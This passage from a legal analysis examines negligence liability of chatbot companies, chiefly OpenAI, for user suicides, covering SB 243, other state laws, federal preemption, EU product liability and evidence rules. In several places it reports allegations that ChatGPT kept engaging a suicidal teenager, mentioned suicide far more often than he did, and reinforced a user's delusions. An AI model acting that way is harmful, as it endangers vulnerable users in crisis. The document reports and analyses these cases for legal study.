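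The most popular reply overall acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to do something close to this. The result suggests that users object more to referrals given without acknowledgment than to referrals in general. Of those who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis help, 98 percent thought it should do so.

Whether these suggestions work is less clear. People who had received them more often were not clearly more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (the odds ratio was 1.09, with wide uncertainty, where 1 means no association). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly associated with contacting a trusted person, with an odds ratio of 2. The survey cannot show that the suggestion caused the contact, since people with supportive friends may have prompted the suggestion.

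If the association is causal, a trusted contact may do more good than another hotline number. But the most common reason people gave for confiding in AI, chosen by 62 percent, was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone. OpenAI's system works only if the user nominates someone in advance, so the people who most need it may be among the least likely to turn it on.

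## Statutes, regulators and professional guidelines

A few states now require some of the safeguards that AI companies first adopted voluntarily. If a company breaks one of these laws and a user is harmed, the user's family can rely on negligence per se, under which the violation itself can prove breach. The family may then not have to persuade jurors that a careful company would have done more.

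### How a broken statute can prove breach

The plaintiff must show that the defendant violated the statute, that the harm is of the kind the legislature wanted to prevent, and that the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the harm.

A claim can fail even when the defendant clearly violated a statute. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and waves washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because Parliament had required pens to stop animals from infecting one another.

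States differ on how far violating a statute proves negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a case about a man who drove a buggy at night without lights, New York's highest court held that an unexcused violation of a safety statute is negligence in itself. In California, a violation raises a presumption of negligence, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Massachusetts treats a violation only as evidence for jurors to weigh, and New York treats violations of city ordinances and agency rules the same way.

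Even New York courts excuse some violations of safety statutes. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a brother and sister walked on the wrong side of a highway because traffic was much heavier on the other side. The court declined to find them negligent because obeying the rule would have put them in more danger. A chatbot company might offer a similar excuse if it stopped showing hotline notices to a user who left whenever one appeared. It would need good evidence that the notices put the user at risk, since that risk is much less obvious than the danger of oncoming cars.

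### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, is the chatbot statute most likely to matter in the San Francisco cases. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so ChatGPT probably falls within it even though OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose assistant. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. JCOTS reports a concern that exemptions in laws like this may let mainstream providers avoid regulation, but the word "only" makes it difficult for OpenAI to claim this one.

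The company's central duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and it may not let the chatbot talk to users without one. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. The company must also publish the protocol's details.

A company with no protocol for responding to mentions of suicide clearly violates the statute. The statute is harder to apply when a company's protocol usually works but fails once. The company would argue that it only had to *maintain* a protocol. The user's family would reply that a protocol that doesn't respond when someone plainly mentions suicide is not the one the legislature described. If every missed message were a violation, the statute would come close to strict liability, because no detector catches everything. A court might therefore excuse an occasional miss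 but not a known, repeated failure in long conversations.

The law also leaves out much of what the families complain about. It does not mention delusions or require a company to end a conversation, have a person review it or alert a relative. A company could send every required notice while its chatbot reinforced a user's delusions for months. If that user then killed his mother, as Suzanne Adams's son did, a negligence per se claim would probably fail because the crisis protocol addresses suicide and self-harm by users.

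Another problem is that courts usually presume a new statute does not apply to earlier events. Most, if not all, of the conversations behind the twelve cases that Judge Murphy grouped in February 2026 took place before the law took effect. The families' own lawyers complained of a "complete lack of regulatory or industry oversight" in their November 2025 memorandum, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court.

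Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his case is a better test of SB 243. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports an allegation that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. SB 243 required neither step. To prove a violation of the crisis protocol, his father would need to show a different failure, such as not referring Mathias to a crisis line. OpenAI would also argue that the law was meant for users in California, and Mathias lived in Lebanon.

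When a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the AI from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The text leaves unclear whether a company "knows" a user's age when its software has only estimated it. Ordinary negligence law is stricter on this point because what the company should have known also counts.

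SB 243 lets injured people sue under the statute itself, so they do not need to rely on negligence per se. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable attorney's fees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because the damages could be large. If a company failed to send a teenager 30 break reminders and a court counted each as a separate violation, the minimum would be $30,000. But the violation must have injured the plaintiff, and failing to send a reminder every three hours could hardly have caused a death that followed a 20-minute conversation.

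From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will not show how many people the software missed, and a company with a poor detector could report fewer referrals than a careful competitor.

### Whether obeying the statute is enough

Complying with a safety statute is normally evidence of care but not a complete defense, much like following industry custom. California gives compliance more weight. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a baby suffered severe brain damage from Reye's syndrome after his mother, who read only Spanish, gave him aspirin with a warning in English. Federal regulators required only an English warning. The California Supreme Court adopted that requirement as the standard of care, partly because legislators and agencies were better placed to decide when foreign-language labels were needed.

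OpenAI could argue that the legislature has likewise considered what a chatbot should do in a crisis and settled on a referral. The bill's history gives this argument some support. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required regular independent third-party audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, but the final text contains neither provision. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made substantial changes that the industry had requested.

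The families have a stronger reply in section 22606 of SB 243, under which the statute's duties are cumulative and do not relieve a company of duties under other law. The aspirin rules in *Ramirez* had no such clause to protect a claim that the label needed a Spanish warning. SB 243 therefore appears to set a minimum. It also helps the families even if OpenAI complied, because a company cannot easily argue that crisis referrals are too burdensome when every covered competitor must provide them.

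Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### New York and the laws on AI therapy

California took a different approach from several other states that passed laws in 2025. The table lists the main duties.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Who enforces it |
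|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Maintain a crisis protocol; remind known minors to take breaks | Injured people |
| New York, companion law | Operators of AI companions | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts; remind users that the companion is not human | State attorney general |
| Illinois, therapy law | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Provide therapy only through a licensed professional, who may use AI for support tasks | State licensing department |
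| Nevada, AB 406 | AI providers | Do not present or program a chatbot as a provider of professional mental health care | State |
| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; limit advertising and the sale of personal data | State consumer protection agency |
| Texas, HB 149 | Developers and deployers of AI | Do not intentionally aim an AI system at encouraging self-harm or violence | State attorney general |

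Negligence per se saves the plaintiff work only when the statutory duty is specific enough to check. New York's law requires "reasonable" efforts to detect suicidal messages, so a company with no way of detecting them has clearly violated it. But if the company had a weak detector, the statute adds little, because a court still has to decide whether the company's efforts were reasonable, as jurors would have done without the statute.

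The Illinois and Nevada laws are more specific, but they resemble licensing rules. Under *Brown v. Shyne*, the chiropractor case, a missing license does not prove negligence, because having one would not by itself have prevented the injury. New York's legislature later made practicing medicine without authorization prima facie evidence of negligence if the treatment caused the harm. Elsewhere, a family would probably still need to show what a competent therapist would have done differently.

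These laws matter most for products that claim to treat people. Illinois exempts peer support and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so OpenAI could argue that a sympathetic conversation with ChatGPT falls outside the ban. A chatbot character that calls itself a clinician has a weaker claim to the exemption. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over "Emilie," a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry," according to JCOTS.

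### The 2026 bills and safe harbors

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modeled proposals on SB 243. Most proposals require reminders that the chatbot is not human, protocols for detecting a crisis and referring the user to help, and limits on posing as a licensed professional. Many also require companies to file annual reports on safety and incidents.

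The crisis protocol is the most useful requirement in the new laws for a plaintiff because it specifies both a danger and a precaution. The leading companies already refer users to hotlines, so the laws mostly affect smaller companies and prevent the larger ones from dropping the practice. The state attorney general usually enforces these laws, but under negligence per se a court can still use a statute to set the standard of care, even where the legislature gave victims no right to sue. The company will argue that legislators who left enforcement to the state did not want private lawsuits. Courts that agree may give the violation less weight or none.

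Some legislators wanted stricter duties. A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His fear that it would amount to a ban was reasonable, because almost any chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm on rare occasions. In Virginia, one of two bills sent to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study would have let injured people claim punitive damages for willful or reckless violations.

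A safe harbor protects a company that takes specified steps. Utah offers one to suppliers of mental health chatbots if they file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. Licensed therapists must help develop the chatbot, and the supplier must test that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. The policy must also put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The defense seems aimed at accusations of practicing therapy unlawfully, so it may not protect a company from an ordinary negligence claim. The comparison with therapy would also be hard to make because nobody has measured either risk well enough.

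Texas protects companies from state penalties if they substantially comply with the generative AI guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or a similar framework. Those guidelines mention emotional entanglement between people and chatbots but set no minimum score for detecting a suicidal user. A proposal from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) comes closer to a useful safe harbor. It would base exemptions on safeguards that a company has demonstrated through a risk assessment, or on limits built into the product, such as preventing conversations longer than three hours.

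Kaveladze and colleagues' request for protection from liability would be easier to justify if a legislature required companies, in exchange, to pass an independent test of long conversations, report failures and keep qualified staff in charge. A safe harbor that required only a written policy would protect a company with a good policy even if its detector worked badly.

### The law against aiding suicide

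Four of the first eight coordinated ChatGPT cases base negligence per se on a criminal law that long predates chatbots, which The Volokh Conspiracy identifies as section 401(a) of California's Penal Code. That section makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. The case over Zane Shamblin's death also cites manslaughter law. Tech Justice Law (2026) lists both offenses among the allegations in three suits it filed that October.

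The families can easily meet two of the requirements, because legislators passed section 401 to prevent suicide and to protect people who might be persuaded into it. The dispute is about whether OpenAI violated the section. The families do not need a criminal conviction and have to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities, but they must show that OpenAI acted deliberately.

Nobody at OpenAI wrote the messages, and courts have not accepted that software can have criminal intent. The families could argue that executives deliberately released a model they knew would encourage some vulnerable users to kill themselves, but knowing that a product will sometimes do harm is different from intending to help a particular person die. In the *McCollum* case over Ozzy Osbourne's music, the court rejected a claim under the same section because selling records to the public was not deliberate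 participation in one listener's suicide. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT replies to one person at a time, but that difference does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended to help a user die.

The First Amendment is a further obstacle. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had encouraged people online to end their lives. It struck down the parts of the state's law that banned advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. The decision does not bind California courts, but OpenAI would cite it.

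Even if the theory survives, the families would have to prove more than ordinary negligence requires, which is only a lack of reasonable care. Section 401 requires a deliberate act, and involuntary manslaughter requires much grosser carelessness. A family that could prove either could almost certainly prove breach in an ordinary negligence claim. Pleading a crime may still increase the pressure to settle and support a claim for punitive damages. It does not clearly help establish duty, because several California appeal courts have held that the presumption of negligence applies only where the defendant already owed a duty of care.

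No judge appears to have ruled on the theory by early December 2026, when The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits.

### Regulators, psychologists and technical standards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, starting with a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. At that time, the FDA had not authorized any such device. The committee's advice does not legally bind companies, but a plaintiff could use the public discussion to show that experts had identified a danger by that date.

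In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products, most of which it does not regulate if they are low-risk and make no claims about disease. This gives companies a reason to market their products as emotional support instead of treatment. When Woebot shut its therapy app in 2025, its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. A lack of FDA regulation is not evidence of whether a company took reasonable care with its chatbot.

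FDA approval could protect a company more than most statutes do. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks state negligence claims that would impose requirements on the device different from the FDA's. An easier route, based mainly on a device's similarity to one already on the market, usually does not block such claims. The maker of a therapy chatbot with the stricter approval might therefore avoid a lawsuit that OpenAI would have to defend over ChatGPT.

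The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has not yet set a standard. JCOTS reports that in September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Because an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, jurors should give it almost no weight when deciding breach. The companies' answers could be more useful evidence if a plaintiff obtained them. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter warning about deaths and psychiatric crises. This letter also has limited use as evidence. After that month OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody had warned it, but the letter does not show what OpenAI knew when Adam Raine died four months earlier.

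The state lawsuits of October 2026 could eventually produce more legal authority. Bernard and Hendrix point out that courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. But a ruling that OpenAI misled parents would not by itself prove that its safeguards were inadequate.

Professional bodies have no power to regulate AI companies. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory that warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment and called for stronger protections for vulnerable users. An expert witness could explain the advisory to jurors, who might take it seriously because psychologists know the risks better than software engineers do. OpenAI could object that psychologists compete with chatbots for clients, but that is a weak reason to ignore clinical advice. It could argue more persuasively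 that a warning to the public does not specify how a company should design its product.

Technical standards have a similar status. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, and so is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A court could let an expert cite a published standard and let jurors weigh it, much as the Iowa court did with the standard about baseball dugouts. Most current AI standards describe how a company should assess and document its risks. A court can use them to see whether a company skipped a sensible step, but they give little guidance on how often a crisis safeguard may fail.

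### Federal bills and the override of state law

Congress could change this by passing its own rules or by blocking state rules. Of the four federal chatbot bills JCOTS lists, the KIDS Act has gone furthest, having passed the House of Representatives. It would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would impose duties similar to those in the KIDS Act and stop states from legislating on the same matters. None of the four had become law by August 2026, and none appears to have done so by early December.

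There is a broader dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes President Trump's November 2025 call for a single federal standard, which he followed with an executive order a month later. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state's statutes or negligence law, but it can put pressure on legislators. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the administration threatened to withhold broadband funding, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might lose $900 million. The administration let companion chatbot laws with protections for children proceed. According to JCOTS, the order's exemption for child safety led several states to concentrate on minors, which may leave distressed adults with less protection.

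In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Such a law could end many of the families' negligence claims before a jury heard them.

A House draft from June, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI might argue that a lawsuit over how it trained GPT-4o is an attempt to enforce such a law. That argument would be harder to make against a lawsuit over a missing hotline notice or a failure to monitor conversations, because these concern how the company runs ChatGPT after developing the model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft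 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Small differences in the wording of a federal AI law could decide whether state negligence claims survive. The Supreme Court has often read a federal ban on state "requirements" to include negligence duties. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), over a death caused by a boat's unguarded propeller, it held that a ban on a state "law or regulation" did not bar negligence claims. The federal boating statute also expressly preserved those claims. A similar clause in a federal AI bill could help families keep theirs.

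In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care would help the families only if the law let them sue over a breach or allowed state courts to use the duty in negligence cases. If only a federal agency could enforce it, the families might lose more from the override of state laws than they gained from the duty.

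### The European Union's alternative

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Like strict liability in America, it does not require proof of negligence. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. The directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, so OpenAI could not avoid it by calling ChatGPT a service. The damage can include medically recognized psychological harm, which helps people who survived a breakdown.

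A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and the needs of its intended users. They would still have to decide how safe a chatbot should be for someone who is suicidal, and much of the argument about adequate safeguards would remain. But a company could lose even if it had tested carefully and followed every sensible practice in its industry.

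The directive also helps plaintiffs obtain evidence, which is harder to get in many European courts than in American ones. If the plaintiff has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. This is much like negligence per se, but it concerns defect rather than breach. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the plaintiff may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

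Companies keep some defenses, and can generally argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may limit this defense. The argument would be weak for defects that appear in long conversations, since OpenAI has described the problem. A company also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it makes after the product's release.

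A chatbot company's best argument may be that the harm came from information, which the introductory text of the EU's new product liability directive excludes from the meaning of a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, a reader was injured after following a newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. The EU's highest court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The company would compare its chatbot's replies to that advice. A family would answer that the defect lay in the software that generated the replies, much as Garcia argued in Florida. European courts have not yet decided between these views.

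The start date will also cause disputes, because companies update chatbots continually. An injury from a version released before December 9 generally falls under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software was a product. A substantial update can count as a new product, so the court may first have to decide which version of the chatbot the person used.

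## What evidence could prove the standard in court

American families will use expert witnesses, the defendant's files, rival products and scientific studies to prove what a careful company would have done. The judge decides which evidence jurors may consider and for what purpose, so they may never learn of a fact that looks damning in a complaint.

### Who can testify as an expert

A family might call a safety engineer to explain what software could have detected, a product designer to explain how a safeguard would have affected other users, and a clinician to explain what this user needed. Hardly anyone is qualified in all three fields, and the company's lawyers will try to stop each witness from testifying outside their own.

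*Lyons* and *Gavalas* are in federal court, where Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Under the version in force since December 2023, the side calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts accept it. They apply the rule to engineers as well as scientists.

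California's rule is similar. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a small maker of dental implants blamed the university for ruining a clinical trial. Its expert estimated the lost profits by comparing it with six of the largest companies in the industry. The implant maker had about $1.8 million in revenue in 1998, while one of the smaller companies in the comparison had about $18.5 million. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the California Supreme Court (2012) agreed. Judges must exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if it relies on the wrong type of material, or if the material does not support the expert's reasoning. They must not choose between two experts who both reason soundly.

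An expert who told jurors that a five-person startup should have had OpenAI's team of human reviewers could face the same objection as the expert in *Sargon*. A comparison between OpenAI and Google would be much less open to that objection.

Judge Kuhl's ruling in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), made before the trial against Meta and YouTube, is the best guide to how a California judge might treat experts on software. The companies tried to exclude eleven witnesses who planned to testify that social media can harm young people's mental health. Arturo Béjar, who used to lead safety engineering teams at Meta, had no clinical training. After leaving the company, he had tested whether Instagram's safety features worked. No academic literature supported his method, but Kuhl accepted it because safety engineers test products this way. She let him testify that certain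 features encourage excessive use, but not that they cause depression or self-harm.

Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist, had the opposite problem. She leads a team that treats young people who harm themselves, and she had sat on Meta's panel of suicide experts. Kuhl did not let her testify on whether social media causes harm in general, because treating patients had not given her a reliable way to decide whether a notification or a photo filter causes self-harm, and she had not studied the research thoroughly. A judge could still let a clinician like Rubaek describe how a competent helper responds to a suicidal person, but an engineer would probably have to testify on whether software could do the same.

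Kuhl also let the experts use the companies' internal documents to explain their opinions, but they could not tell jurors what the companies had intended, or that the companies "knew or should have known" of the danger. Jurors have to draw those inferences themselves. In January 2026, according to MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026), she allowed doctors to give opinions about causation that they had formed while treating a plaintiff. Her rulings mostly concerned causation and do not bind Judge Schulman, but the limits on each witness's expertise would apply to breach too.

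A lack of published research does not automatically disqualify an expert. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), which Kuhl followed, a California appeal court let experts testify that diesel exhaust had caused a man's lymphoma, although no study had reached that conclusion. The court reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their cases because the science is unfinished. But in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another appeal court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had relied on a single drug trial despite its researchers' warning that the result might be a false positive. An expert on chatbots should therefore rely on several kinds of evidence rather than one striking number.

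An independent engineer may be hard to find. According to the plaintiffs in the social media cases, Meta had estimated that fewer than ten people in the world had Béjar's qualifications, and that most of them were retired or working for competitors. Chatbot safety is a newer field, so many of its experts will have worked for the defendant or a rival. Lawyers will ask them about grudges and shareholdings.

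### The company's own documents

Some useful documents are public, such as the rules a company writes for its models and the reports it publishes when it releases a model. Families can demand others before trial, including risk reviews, records of launch decisions and counts of earlier incidents.

Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, but a company usually cannot object to its own statements on this ground. Federal courts apply this exception to anything employees said about their work while they held the job. California's exception is narrower and usually requires that the company authorized the employee to speak for it. A junior engineer's worried message is therefore easier to use in *Gavalas*, a federal case, than in *Raine*, a California state case. In either court, a family could offer the message just to show that someone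 had warned the company, not that the warning was correct.

The Raines rely heavily on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules twice. Under guidelines from 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with rules under which the model should offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died, OpenAI left self-harm off a list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking "extra care." According to a *News Alert* (2025) about the complaint, these changes shifted the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

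The documents do not fully support the claim that OpenAI deliberately removed its safeguards. The 2022 guideline, which the complaint reproduces, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, but the family's lawyers describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Crisis lines also teach their volunteers to stay in the conversation. Under the February 2025 rules, the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm," Time reported. That rule is OpenAI's best answer to the claim about its safeguards, but it may also be the family's best evidence of breach, because jurors can compare it with what ChatGPT wrote.

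California courts let jurors consider a defendant's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car answering an emergency call, the state's Supreme Court held that the police department's rules on emergency driving were relevant evidence of due care. Such rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are workable. OpenAI's own rules require its chatbot to avoid encouraging self-harm, so the company would have difficulty arguing to jurors that nobody could expect this of a chatbot.

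Breaking an internal rule does not by itself prove negligence. If it did, a company with ambitious rules would owe its users more than a company with none. The Minnesota Supreme Court refused to admit a streetcar company's rules for this reason in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898). The court feared that companies would be better off adopting no rules if their caution could be used as evidence against them.

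That worry is only partly convincing for AI companies. OpenAI cannot train a model or grade its replies without writing down what it wants, and SB 243 now requires covered companies to publish their crisis protocols. Companies have more freedom over what else they publish and how frankly their staff discuss risks. They may also ask lawyers to run safety reviews in the hope of keeping the reviews confidential, but legal privilege protects requests for legal advice, not underlying facts such as test scores. Judges can reduce the incentive to stay silent by telling jurors clearly that a company may aim higher than the law requires.

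Launch decisions are harder to interpret. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's release up to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. It quotes an unnamed employee as saying that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. To use this as proof, the family would probably need the employee to testify. They would also have to show that the haste contributed to Adam's death. The team that later called the process "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, and a few more weeks of that work might have revealed nothing about suicidal teenagers. Adam died eleven months after the launch, so OpenAI's testing during those months may matter more than any it skipped before release.

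Reports about other users can show that a company had notice of a danger. California courts admit evidence of other accidents if the circumstances were similar and the accidents were not too far apart in time. For chatbots, similar circumstances might mean the same model version and the same kind of failure. The case of a user whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced would not clearly count as similar to that of a teenager who asked it about suicide. OpenAI would also object that it could not fairly defend itself over dozens of tragedies in one trial.

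Both sides will quote selectively from the user's conversations, and court rules generally let the opponent add whatever else jurors need to understand a passage. Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death, citing his statement to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. But a message telling ChatGPT about those thoughts would also help the family argue that OpenAI should have taken more care with him.

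### Whether a safeguard was feasible

A family has to show that the company could have used the precaution at the time, at a tolerable cost. It may be able to point to similar technology that the company already uses for another purpose. The Raines allege that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books and refused to make an image of a public figure for Adam, yet kept talking with him about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but only to take extra care over self-harm.

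This contrast proves less than it seems to, though jurors may find it infuriating. The complaint uses these examples to argue that OpenAI could end dangerous conversations, but in the ones it quotes, ChatGPT only refused a single request, and after refusing the image it offered to help with something else. OpenAI was already training its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions in a similar way. Recognizing a request for a named book is also much easier than deciding whether someone's despair has become dangerous, and a mistaken refusal does the reader less harm. The copyright evidence would do more to show what OpenAI chose to prioritize than to show that a reliable crisis safeguard existed.

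OpenAI's own self-harm detection software is a closer comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems found 377 messages with self-harm content. If the software flagged those messages as they arrived, OpenAI could not argue that detecting them was impossible, and it would have to explain why it did so little in response. If someone ran the software on the transcript after his death, the count shows what it could have detected but not what information OpenAI had at the time. The complaint also alleges that the software gave the last image Adam uploaded a risk score of zero. OpenAI could use that to show the limits of automatic detection, but the family would answer that a careful company would have considered the image together with months of earlier messages.

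Word counts are more useful as evidence for some conversations than for others. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias Habib's father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Neither word would normally trigger a suicide detector. A clinician would have to explain to jurors how a discussion of Greek philosophy had become dangerous, and an engineer would have to show that software could have detected the danger.

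A rival company's use of a safeguard can prove that the precaution was affordable, as the use of safety glass did in *Trimarco*. Proving that the safeguard worked is harder, because the rival is not a party to the case and will resist revealing how often its detector fails. A court can order the rival to hand over its failure records under a confidentiality order. Without those records, the family may have only a press release as evidence that the safeguard worked.

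### Improvements made after the harm

Companies often improve a product after someone has been hurt, and jurors could easily take the improvement as an admission of fault. In an English railway case in 1869, Baron Bramwell mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before." American courts usually keep evidence of these improvements from the jury when the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, partly because they fear that companies would otherwise delay repairs.

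Under Federal Rule 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff cannot use later measures that would have made the harm less likely to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. But a court may admit them for other purposes. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a state version of the rule, lists the usual ones, which are to contradict a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, to prove ownership, control or feasibility.

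A company can often block the feasibility exception by conceding that the measure was feasible. OpenAI could admit that it was able to alert parents in early 2025 and argue that doing so was unnecessary or risky. The later alerts would then be much harder to put before a jury. The legal treatise chapter *Admissibility for Other Purposes* warns that feasibility and negligence are often almost the same question, so reading the exception generously could leave little of the rule. A plaintiff can also use later changes to contradict a witness, as Birch, a federal appeals judge, held in a 1995 product case. If an OpenAI executive testified that GPT-4o had the best possible safeguards in April 2025, the plaintiff might be able to introduce everything the company added that autumn.

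California's Evidence Code section 1151 is narrower than the federal rule because it mentions only "negligence or culpable conduct." *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a California Supreme Court case, concerned a vehicle accident that the plaintiff blamed on an aluminum gear box. Three years after the accident, the company began making the part from stronger iron. The court held that jurors could hear about the change because section 1151 does not cover strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep an improvement out of evidence.

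Justice Clark dissented, pointing out that car makers change hundreds of things every year for reasons unrelated to safety. His objection applies even more strongly to chatbots, which can change several times a month. A new model that handles suicidal users better may also be cheaper and faster, so jurors could not tell from its release why OpenAI built it.

*Ault* gives the Raines and the other California families a reason to keep their product claims. Schulman could let jurors consider a later safeguard when deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, but tell them to ignore it when deciding whether OpenAI was careless. Jurors would probably find that difficult. If he decides that ChatGPT is a service and dismisses the strict liability claims, the families can no longer use later safeguards to prove a defect. The families in federal court already can't, because Rule 407 also bars using them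 to prove a design defect.

Neither rule clearly settles what counts as a later measure. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) points out that Rule 407 never defines "subsequent remedial measures," the phrase in its title, and that courts read it differently. This matters for OpenAI's blog post of August 26, 2025, which promised improvements but also contained the company's admission about long conversations. The improvements look like remedial measures, but many courts treat an investigation or explanation after an accident as separate from the repair. Under that approach, jurors could read the admission without hearing about the improvements. Courts also generally do not apply these rules to changes made by someone other than the defendant, so Google's later safeguards could be admissible against OpenAI if relevant.

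### What the company could have known at the time

Jurors must judge negligence by what a careful company would have known before the harm, even if they hear about a later discovery. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men in an English hospital were paralyzed after an anesthetic became contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Doctors learned of that danger only after the men's operations in 1947. Lord Justice Denning refused to look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles," and the men lost their case.

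The same safeguard can therefore be an improvement made after the harm in one chatbot case and a precaution that was already available in another. The table compares the timing of some of OpenAI's actions with that of two deaths.

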